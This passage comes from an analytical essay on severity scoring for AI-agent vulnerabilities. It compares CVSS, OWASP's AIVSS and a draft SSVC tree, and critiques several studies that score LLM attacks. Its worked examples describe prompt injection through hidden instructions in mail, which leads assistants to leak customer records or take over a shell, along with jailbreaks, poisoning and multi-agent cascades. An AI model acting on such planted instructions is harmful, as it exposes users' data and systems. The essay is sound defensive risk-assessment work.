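OWASP cites this flaw as a case where the agent's abilities, rather than the technical weakness, cause most of the risk. But if the flaw is scored as needing no user interaction (UI:N), the agent factors add 2.3 points instead of 5.0, and the technical weakness accounts for most of the score.

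### The mail assistant with and without tools

Three versions of the mail assistant show how much difference tools make. One only summarises mail. Another can also look up customer records and send mail. The third can run commands on its own server. None has a filter against hidden instructions, and the versions with tools act without asking for approval. A reasonable scorer might choose these values:

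| Factor | No tools | Customer records | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | **3.0** | **5.5** | **6.5** |

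The multi-agent score is 0.5, even though the customer-records service isn't an agent, because one of OWASP's examples gives 0.5 for "one or two downstream systems".

With the default multipliers, and with CVSS scores after version 4.0's small correction, the results are:

| Assistant and damage | CVSS 4.0 | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| No tools: a false answer | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Customer record leaks, counted outside | 6.3 | 8.3 |
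| Customer record leaks, counted inside | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| Customer record leaks, counted in both | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Shell: the outsider takes over the server | 8.7 | 9.5 |

The assistants' scores span 3.4 points under CVSS and 2.8 under AIVSS, so AIVSS separates them less, even though it was designed to take account of tools. CVSS already gives a higher score when a tool lets the attacker do more damage, and AIVSS then moves every score towards 10.

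The narrower range reduces the effect of boundary disputes. The three ways of counting the customer record give scores that differ by up to 2.0 points under CVSS and 0.9 under AIVSS. The choice can still determine whether the flaw is rated High or Critical, because AIVSS uses whatever boundary the analyst drew for CVSS.

Tools make more difference to the score when the damage stays the same. Suppose the hidden instruction can only make the assistant report false bank details. CVSS gives this flaw 5.3 in all three versions of the assistant. AIVSS gives it 6.7 without tools, 7.8 with access to customer records and 8.3 with a shell, although the attack uses neither tool.

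### Reach counted twice

OWASP tells analysts to rate damage to subsequent systems by "the full scope of systems the compromised agent can reach", including those it reaches through tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then add to the score again for the same connections.

This happens in OWASP's example of a cascading failure. An attacker sends a message to a customer-service agent, which passes it on and causes errors in the agents behind it. The CVSS vector records High losses of integrity and availability in those other agents. OWASP then gives multi-agent a 1 because the failure spreads between agents. Removing each in turn shows what the overlap adds:

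| Spread to other agents counted in | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| CVSS only | 7.1 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| The multi-agent factor only | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Both, as OWASP does | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |

Counting the spread once raises the score by 0.4, and counting it again adds 0.3. The second increase is smaller because a higher CVSS score leaves less room for the agent factors to raise the total. Double counting is a fault in the design, but it rarely changes a score by much, and it hardly affects flaws that already score above 9.

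OWASP doesn't answer this objection directly. It could reply that SC, SI and SA measure the damage from one attack, while the factors describe how easily an agent could make that damage worse. That distinction would work if analysts rated the damage and the factors separately, but OWASP's examples use the same connection to justify both ratings.

They also place the boundary inconsistently. In the water treatment example, false data makes the agent shut down a city's water supply. The CVSS vector shows no damage to subsequent systems, so the pumps must belong to the vulnerable system. Yet the multi-agent factor gets a 1 because the agent works with "downstream physical infrastructure systems".

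Defences can also count more than once. If the mail assistant's shell runs in a sandbox that contains the attack, CVSS records only Low losses. The same sandbox could also justify scores of 0.5 for autonomy and for tools, and a mitigation factor of 0.67. The AIVSS score would then be 5.2, slightly below the CVSS score of 5.3. With a mitigation factor of 1, it would be 7.8.

### A score for the agent or for the flaw

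A more serious objection, raised by the false bank details, is that an AIVSS score mostly describes the agent, so it gives an owner little help in deciding which flaw to fix first. If two flaws in the same agent have the same factor values, AIVSS keeps them in their CVSS order and only moves their scores closer together.

OWASP says AARS is specific to each vulnerability, and its examples partly support this. In the example of a tampered software library, the language factor is scored 0 because the attack doesn't depend on language, even though the agent presumably accepts prompts. The definitions, however, base scores on what the agent can do rather than what the attack uses. Two careful analysts could therefore reach different sums if one followed the examples and the other the definitions.

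In one of the scored examples, an attacker uses an agent to run a deepfake, a convincing imitation of a real person, and extort money from a chief executive. The agent has no evident flaw and works as the attacker wants. Its high marks for autonomy and tools reflect how dangerous it is, but the victim's company can't use them to work out what to patch.

OWASP's best reply is its advice that owners restrict an agent's tools, autonomy or memory when the agent factors add more to the total than the CVSS score does. This is sound for prompt injection, which no patch reliably prevents. But OWASP goes too far when it adds that patching alone won't materially reduce the risk, because a complete patch removes the flaw and leaves nothing to score. The formula has no exception for that case, so the assistant whose goals drifted would still get 6.3 with a CVSS score of 0.

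The factors would be more useful for comparing agents than flaws. A firm choosing between two assistants could compare their sums of 3.0 and 6.5 before anyone had found a flaw in either.

### From an average to an uplift

AIVSS has changed a good deal between versions. Precize, a security firm, lists Scope among the metrics of version 0.5, along with a multiplier for complex models. The text of version 0.5 contains neither, so Precize was probably describing an earlier draft.

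In version 0.5, OWASP averaged the CVSS score with the sum of ten agent factors:

`AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × threat multiplier`

OWASP gave the CVSS score and the agent's score equal weight, on the principle that the flaw and the agent matter equally. The method was meant to correct CVSS scores that were too low, but the average falls below the CVSS score whenever the agent's score is the lower of the two. The score for an agent that spread malware through its tools fell from 9.4 under CVSS to 8.7, and the score for one that kept an administrator's credentials fell from 8.7 to 7.6.

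Some of the sums were also wrong. For the malware example, OWASP printed an AARS of 8.5, but the listed factors add up to 7.0, which would have given a final score of 8.0. OWASP also printed sums that were 0.5 too high for each of the access-control, cascading-failure, orchestration, impersonation and memory examples.

Version 0.8 corrects the addition and replaces the average with the uplift. It also removes goal-driven planning from the factors and adds language. The malware example now scores 9.9. Version 0.5 suggested a threat multiplier of 0.91 for an unreported exploit. Version 0.8 lowers it to 0.5 but applies it only to the uplift.

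Both formulas remain in use, so readers need the version number to interpret an AIVSS score. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an August study of a protocol that lets agents make payments, still averages the two scores and includes a mitigation factor. It uses averaging to keep the result between 0 and 10, which the version 0.8 formula also does. In one of its calculations, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.9 ends up with a score of 6.3. Under version 0.8, that flaw could score below 8.9 only if the agent had at least partial defences.

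### Judgement in the weights

None of the weights comes from data on attacks. OWASP acknowledges this for the 0.67 for strong mitigation, calling it provisional and saying it will adjust the value as organisations report results. It gives no similar explanation for treating the ten factors equally. In version 0.5, OWASP said it had "adjusted" the AARS values in its examples "to align with the specified risk ranking", so those examples aren't evidence that the method ranks risks correctly.

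CVSS also relies on expert judgement, but FIRST fitted the scores to its experts' comparisons. OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025, and the results don't match the AIVSS scores well. Respondents ranked access-control violations as the most severe risk, with attacks on critical systems and goal manipulation close behind, but goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten examples. Cascading failures ranked near the bottom of the survey but have an AIVSS score of 9.4.

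The mismatch isn't conclusive, since respondents ranked whole categories while each score applies to one scenario. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", which overstates its independence because the respondents were OWASP's own contributors. OWASP also says the results support a weighted approach, although its formula gives every factor the same weight.

OWASP's main reply is that users should rely on severity bands rather than decimals. It warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning they rank flaws but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The CVSS scores that go into the formula are also ordinal, yet the formula subtracts them from 10 and multiplies the result.

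A separate tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, lists what to fix first without calculating a new score. It pairs each flaw with the agent risks it affects and sorts the pairs by whether an assessor has confirmed the risk, then by CVSS severity.

### The decision tree

OWASP is also working with outside partners on a version of SSVC for agents, intended for use alongside the score. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* sets out a draft. An analyst assesses whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how powerful the agent is, and how much damage a compromise could do to the organisation. The result is one of four priorities, ranging from "defer" to "immediate" and including "out-of-cycle", which means fixing the flaw ahead of the normal schedule.

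| Exploitation | Agent | Contained impact | Significant impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public method | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public method | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
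| Public method | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

A copilot needs human oversight and can't run code. A specialist acts with significant autonomy in a defined area. A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems.

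The level comes from twelve factors, each with three possible values. A single table of every combination would have more than half a million rows, so the GitHub user ahouseholder (2025), in *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, divided the factors into three groups. One group covers the agent's power to act. Within it, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Execution Power* rates tool use as viewer if the agent can only read, operator if it can make changes in a controlled environment, and administrator if it has full control of privileged systems. Another group covers how the agent adapts to its surroundings, including its work with other agents, and the last covers how predictable it is.

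CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* says organisations should set this level for the whole system, not for each flaw. This is clearer than OWASP's mixed approach to its factors. It also means that only one of the three inputs, exploitation, clearly varies between flaws in the same agent. The tree uses neither the CVSS nor the AIVSS score, although OWASP describes SSVC as a way to turn its scores into decisions.

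For the mail assistant, the version without tools is probably a copilot, and the other two are specialists. Assuming the attack method is public, the priority is out-of-cycle if the customer records matter to a major business function, but only scheduled if the shell runs on a server nobody depends on, even though CVSS and AIVSS both score the shell higher. Nobody has to decide whether the records service is part of the assistant, because the only relevant question in the tree is what the agent can affect. But a flaw that only produces false answers gets the same priority as one that leaks every record.

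The tree is unfinished, and CERT/CC's introduction to it is still a placeholder. In *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, ahouseholder proposes cutting the factors to ten. The new list would add the right to run code, which the definition of a copilot already mentions, and access to critical systems. ahouseholder leaves open whether access to critical systems is a new factor or another name for the impact on the organisation. If it becomes a new factor and the impact question stays, the tree will also count reach twice.

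### FIRST's rules for extensions

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* and *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) allow organisations to extend CVSS by adding metrics, but not by changing the existing ones. The AIVSS formula complies because it adds to a finished CVSS score. Anyone can still recover the original score from the vector.

FIRST limits SC, SI and SA to damage that an attacker can reasonably be expected to cause, but OWASP tells analysts to consider every system the agent can reach. For an agent with a dozen connections, the same flaw could get SC:N from an analyst who follows FIRST and SC:H from one who follows OWASP. The metric would have the same name and values but a different meaning. OWASP could fix this by telling analysts to score the flaw under FIRST's rules and account for the agent's wider reach only in the tools and multi-agent factors, which would also remove most of the double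 counting.

FIRST's guides also suggest a vector format for extensions. Version 0.5 of AIVSS used a short vector to give the CVSS score and the AARS separately. Version 0.8 reports a single number and makes the rest optional, although its template for machine-readable reports requires the CVSS vector and all ten factor values. An assessor who publishes only 7.1 for the drifting assistant leaves out the UI:A rating and the self-modification value of 1, so readers can't challenge either.

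## What studies found when they scored attacks in bulk

OWASP tested AIVSS on ten examples of its own. Three other studies applied CVSS 3.1 to larger sets of attacks on language models. One rated Scope as Changed for 34 of 56 attacks, another did so for eight of 52 threats, and the third rated it Unchanged throughout. Some of the variation arises because the studies covered different attacks, but experienced scorers also disagree about Scope when they score the same flaw.

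### Agreement between scorers

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person scored four flaws in ordinary software from short written descriptions. Five of the flaws used in the survey tested the Scope metric: two cases of cross-site scripting, an SQL injection, and malicious PDFs opened in Adobe Acrobat and in Google Chrome.

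For all five flaws, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. With that split, two participants picked at random would agree about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected if they answered at random. Finn's coefficient, which is 0 when answers agree no more than random ones would and 1 when everyone agrees, was below 0.1 for every flaw.

The split varied little from flaw to flaw. Judging by FIRST's worked examples, Scope is Changed for cross-site scripting and Unchanged for the other three, so the majority was right three times and wrong twice. Some participants may have given their usual answer whatever the flaw. One had never scored a flaw as Changed, because it seemed "almost unachievable".

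These disagreements can move a flaw into a different severity band. The SQL injection needs an administrator's account, and NVD scored it 7.2 (High) with Scope Unchanged, but it would score 9.1 (Critical) with Scope Changed. An earlier study of scoring accuracy by Allodi and colleagues left out Scope because even the experts who design CVSS were debating it.

Participants also disagreed about two other metrics that are hard to score for LLM-integrated applications. For the Acrobat flaw, 60% chose Local as the Attack Vector and 40% chose Network, the same problem that arises with coding agents. In one of the cross-site scripting flaws, the attacker's code sits on a page until somebody visits it, and only 58% said that this required user interaction. FIRST says it does, because the victim has to open the page. EchoLeak's email also had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a question, so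 FIRST's example is another argument for scoring EchoLeak as UI:R.

In a separate question, 57% of participants wrongly thought that the Availability metric covers data as well as the running of the service. NVD seems to have made the same mistake with LangChain's database flaw.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored before, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Years of experience made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted FIRST's documents while scoring were more accurate, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

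Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts had already called troublesome, so their figures don't describe CVSS as a whole. Participants also worked alone, though more than half said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. The survey included no language models and didn't test version 4.0. Agreement on AI agents could well be worse, though this is a guess, because FIRST's boundary examples don't cover them.

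### Why 56 attacks scored so much alike

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI rate 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. The models used CVSS 3.1, SSVC, DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating. DREAD, an old Microsoft method, averages five scores, each out of ten. OWASP Risk Rating, made for web applications, combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact. The researchers averaged the models' answers and checked the reasoning themselves.

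A study of 56 attacks on language models concluded that none of the four scoring methods separates such attacks well. Under CVSS, 55 of the attacks had an Attack Vector of Network, and all 56 had no effect on availability. SSVC gave 47 of them its highest priority, "Immediate", which gives little help in deciding what to fix first.

Low variation isn't always a fault. If eight jailbreaks all get a model to ignore its safety rules and are equally easy to carry out, they should get the same severity score, however ingenious the methods are. The final CVSS scores also vary more than the conclusion suggests. Those for the eight prompt injections range from 5.9 to 9.3.

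Much of the variation between types comes from Scope. Four of the 56 printed scores don't match their vectors, so the averages below are recalculated from the vectors. These averages are only a rough guide because CVSS scores are ordinal.

| Type of attack | Scope Changed | Average score | Average with Scope always Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by someone who can see inside the model | 8 of 8 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
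| Jailbreak by someone who can't | 2 of 8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 of 8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Evasion: small changes to the input that mislead the model | 0 of 8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Extraction of private or training data | 8 of 8 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Inference: finding out whether the training data included a given text | 8 of 8 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| Poisoning and backdoors | 5 of 8 | 7.2 | 6.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest averages is 1.7 points. With Scope Unchanged throughout, it shrinks to less than half of that.

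The reasons for choosing Changed are weak. For inference attacks, Mansour Bahar and Wazan say an attacker could use the information against other systems or users, but a possible later attack is too uncertain to count under FIRST's rule about final outcomes. It is also hard to see why a jailbreak would cross a boundary when the attacker can see inside the model but usually not when the attacker can't. As a result of these choices, inference attacks have the highest average score, although they reveal only whether a text was in the training data.

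Before the main study, the researchers tested the models on nine known flaws, and seven of the nine CVSS vectors matched NVD's exactly. The test couldn't show whether the models recognise a Scope change, because two of the nine vectors used CVSS version 2, which has no Scope metric, and the rest were all Scope Unchanged.

The checking process may also have affected the results. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical marks under OWASP Risk Rating, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations, and it changed some of the marks. This is a problem because the study measures how much marks vary.

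### What happens without connected systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan scored attacks on models, mostly without specifying what each model was connected to. That removes a large source of variation. They gave indirect prompt injection a score of 5.9, with High attack complexity, required user interaction and Scope Unchanged. Keeping those values and changing only what an assistant can do gives:

| What the attacker can make the assistant do | Losses | Score |
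|---|---|---|
| Give a false answer | I:L | 3.1 |
| Send private mail to the attacker and give a false answer | C:H, I:L | 5.9 |
| Run any command on its own server | C:H, I:H, A:H | 7.5 |

These scores span 4.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the study's eight different prompt injections. Missing connections could therefore explain much of why the impact ratings are so similar, including why 56 attacks were rated as causing no loss of availability. They probably explain less of the similarity in Attack Vector ratings, because most attacks on an online model arrive over the network whatever it is connected to. The study never scored the same attack with and without connections, so it can't show how much each cause contributes.

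In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 papers on attacks and defences, then scored threats for a small comparison of four kinds of deployment. Impersonating a user scores 6.4 when the model runs on an outside server, but 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device, because the attacker then needs physical access.

### Six critical threats on one scale and none on the other

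Moia and colleagues also scored their whole list of threats under CVSS 3.1 and OWASP Risk Rating. The six threats they rated Critical under OWASP scored between 5.8 and 8.3 under CVSS.

OWASP Risk Rating averages eight marks for likelihood and, in this study, four for technical impact. Each mark runs from 0 to 9, and an average of 6 or more counts as High. A threat is Critical if both averages are High, as they were for six threats in the study.

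The six CVSS scores were held down mainly because all six attacks have High attack complexity and require another person to act, which cuts exploitability from a possible 3.9 to 1.6. With Low complexity and no user interaction, five of the six would be Critical under CVSS as well, and the other would score 8.3.

OWASP's scale has no score for user interaction. It does score difficulty, and all six threats got only 3 out of 9 for how easy the weakness is to find and 3 for how easy it is to exploit. But they also got 9 for the attackers' skill, motive and numbers, and these outweigh the low scores in the average. Without those three scores, four of the six threats fall to Medium likelihood.

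Accountability, or how well anyone could trace the attack to a person, also raised the results, though CVSS doesn't count it. All six threats got a 9 for it, and without that mark two of them fall to Medium impact. Removing all four marks leaves only one Critical threat.

The gap therefore isn't good evidence that CVSS underrates attacks on language models. The number of people who want to carry out an attack affects its risk, not its severity. A firm deciding what to defend first needs to consider that number, but could do so without changing the severity score.

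Scope narrowed the gap. Moia and colleagues set it to Changed for all six threats and only two others. With Scope Unchanged, the six would have scored between 5.0 and 7.5. OWASP's scale has no equivalent of Scope, so crossing a security boundary affects the score only if it changes the rating of another factor.

OWASP's labels also depend heavily on the cut-offs. One threat averages 5.8 for both likelihood and impact and is rated Medium. Another averages 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact and is rated High, although the product of its averages is lower. One of the six Critical threats has an impact average of exactly 6.0, so one mark less on any impact factor would have made it High. Moia and colleagues describe the marks as their own interpretation. Unless a second team scores the same threats, nobody can tell how many of the six would stay Critical.

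### Scoring a whole attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, scored sequences of steps instead of single attacks. Their example is a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records and uses outside tools such as translators. They drew a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to records. Each branch is one way to reach the goal.

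The researchers used values from the CVE record of a similar flaw to estimate how easy each step was. When an attacker had several options, they counted the easiest one, and when one step had to follow another, they counted the harder one. They added the damage only once, at the attacker's goal.

In the prompt-injection branch for the first goal, the attacker must gain control of what reaches the model. The five ways to do this include stealing a clinician's login, infecting a user's computer and being a malicious user. Infecting the computer is the easiest, with an exploitability of 3.887. The attacker then injects an instruction directly or indirectly, and both options also score 3.887. The only damage is a High loss of integrity, because the assistant gives unsafe advice.

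The whole path therefore has an exploitability of 3.887. With one High loss and Scope Unchanged, the rest of the arithmetic is the same as in NVD's score for EchoLeak and gives the published 7.5. With Scope Changed, the branch would score 8.6:

```
Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.993
Score  = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.51, rounded up to 8.6
```

The values for indirect injection come from CVE-2025-46059, the Gmail flaw for which LangChain disputes responsibility. Nagaraja and Bahsi use only the record's ease-of-attack values, not the disputed code execution. Direct injection relies on another record with the same exploitability, so the branch would still score 7.5 without the Gmail flaw.

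The researchers fix Scope at Unchanged because they define all three goals within the assistant's own security domain, and because a fixed value makes the goals easier to compare. This is the right choice for unsafe advice, since the clinician and the patient aren't systems. It is more doubtful for leaked records, which come from a healthcare platform that the researchers draw as a separate component in a model with eight security boundaries. If the platform has its own access rules, leaking its records may count as a Scope change, as with the mail assistant's document store.

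### Why almost every path scored 7.5

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's tables, 13 of the 15 branches score 7.5. This doesn't support their argument that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found little variation because they scored attacks in isolation, and that scoring whole paths would separate the attacks better.

The method makes it almost inevitable that scores cluster. With Scope Unchanged and exactly one High loss for each goal, 7.5 is the highest score any branch can get, and a branch gets it whenever there is an easy attack path. Putting a model into a larger system doesn't make the scores vary more if the scorer fixes the damage in advance. The researchers acknowledge the clustering and say the scores are more useful for comparing defences.

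Even those comparisons depend on Scope, because CVSS gives attacks that need privileges more weight when Scope is Changed. The table applies the researchers' method for the prompt-injection branch twice, first with their Scope value and then with the other one.

| Defences | Scope Unchanged, as published | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| Protect users' computers | 6.5 | 7.7 |
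| Protect all five ways of reaching the model | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Clean up and structure the prompts | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Protect all five ways and require human approval | 5.3 | 6.1 |

When Scope is set to Unchanged, protecting all five entry points lowers the severity score more than cleaning up the prompts does, and adding human approval doesn't lower it further. When Scope is set to Changed, the first two defences lower the score equally, and adding human approval lowers it by another 0.7. A hospital's choice of defence could therefore depend on a Scope value that the researchers fixed partly for convenience.

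The tree also leaves out a simpler route, because in it an attacker must take over a user's login, computer, connection or key, or be a malicious user, before injecting anything. EchoLeak needed only an email. An outsider who hides an instruction in a reference source that the hospital assistant reads wouldn't need a clinician's login either. Protecting the five ways in wouldn't stop that attack, so the drop from 7.5 to 5.3 overstates how much safer the assistant becomes.

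Counting only the hardest step also gives a path with ten easy steps the same score as a path with one, even though an attacker who has to succeed ten times has more chances to fail and defenders have more chances to notice. FIRST's rule for chains has a similar problem, since it takes the ease of attack from the flaw that lets the attacker in. Neither method estimates how often a whole path would work, and Nagaraja and Bahsi didn't test their paths on a running system.
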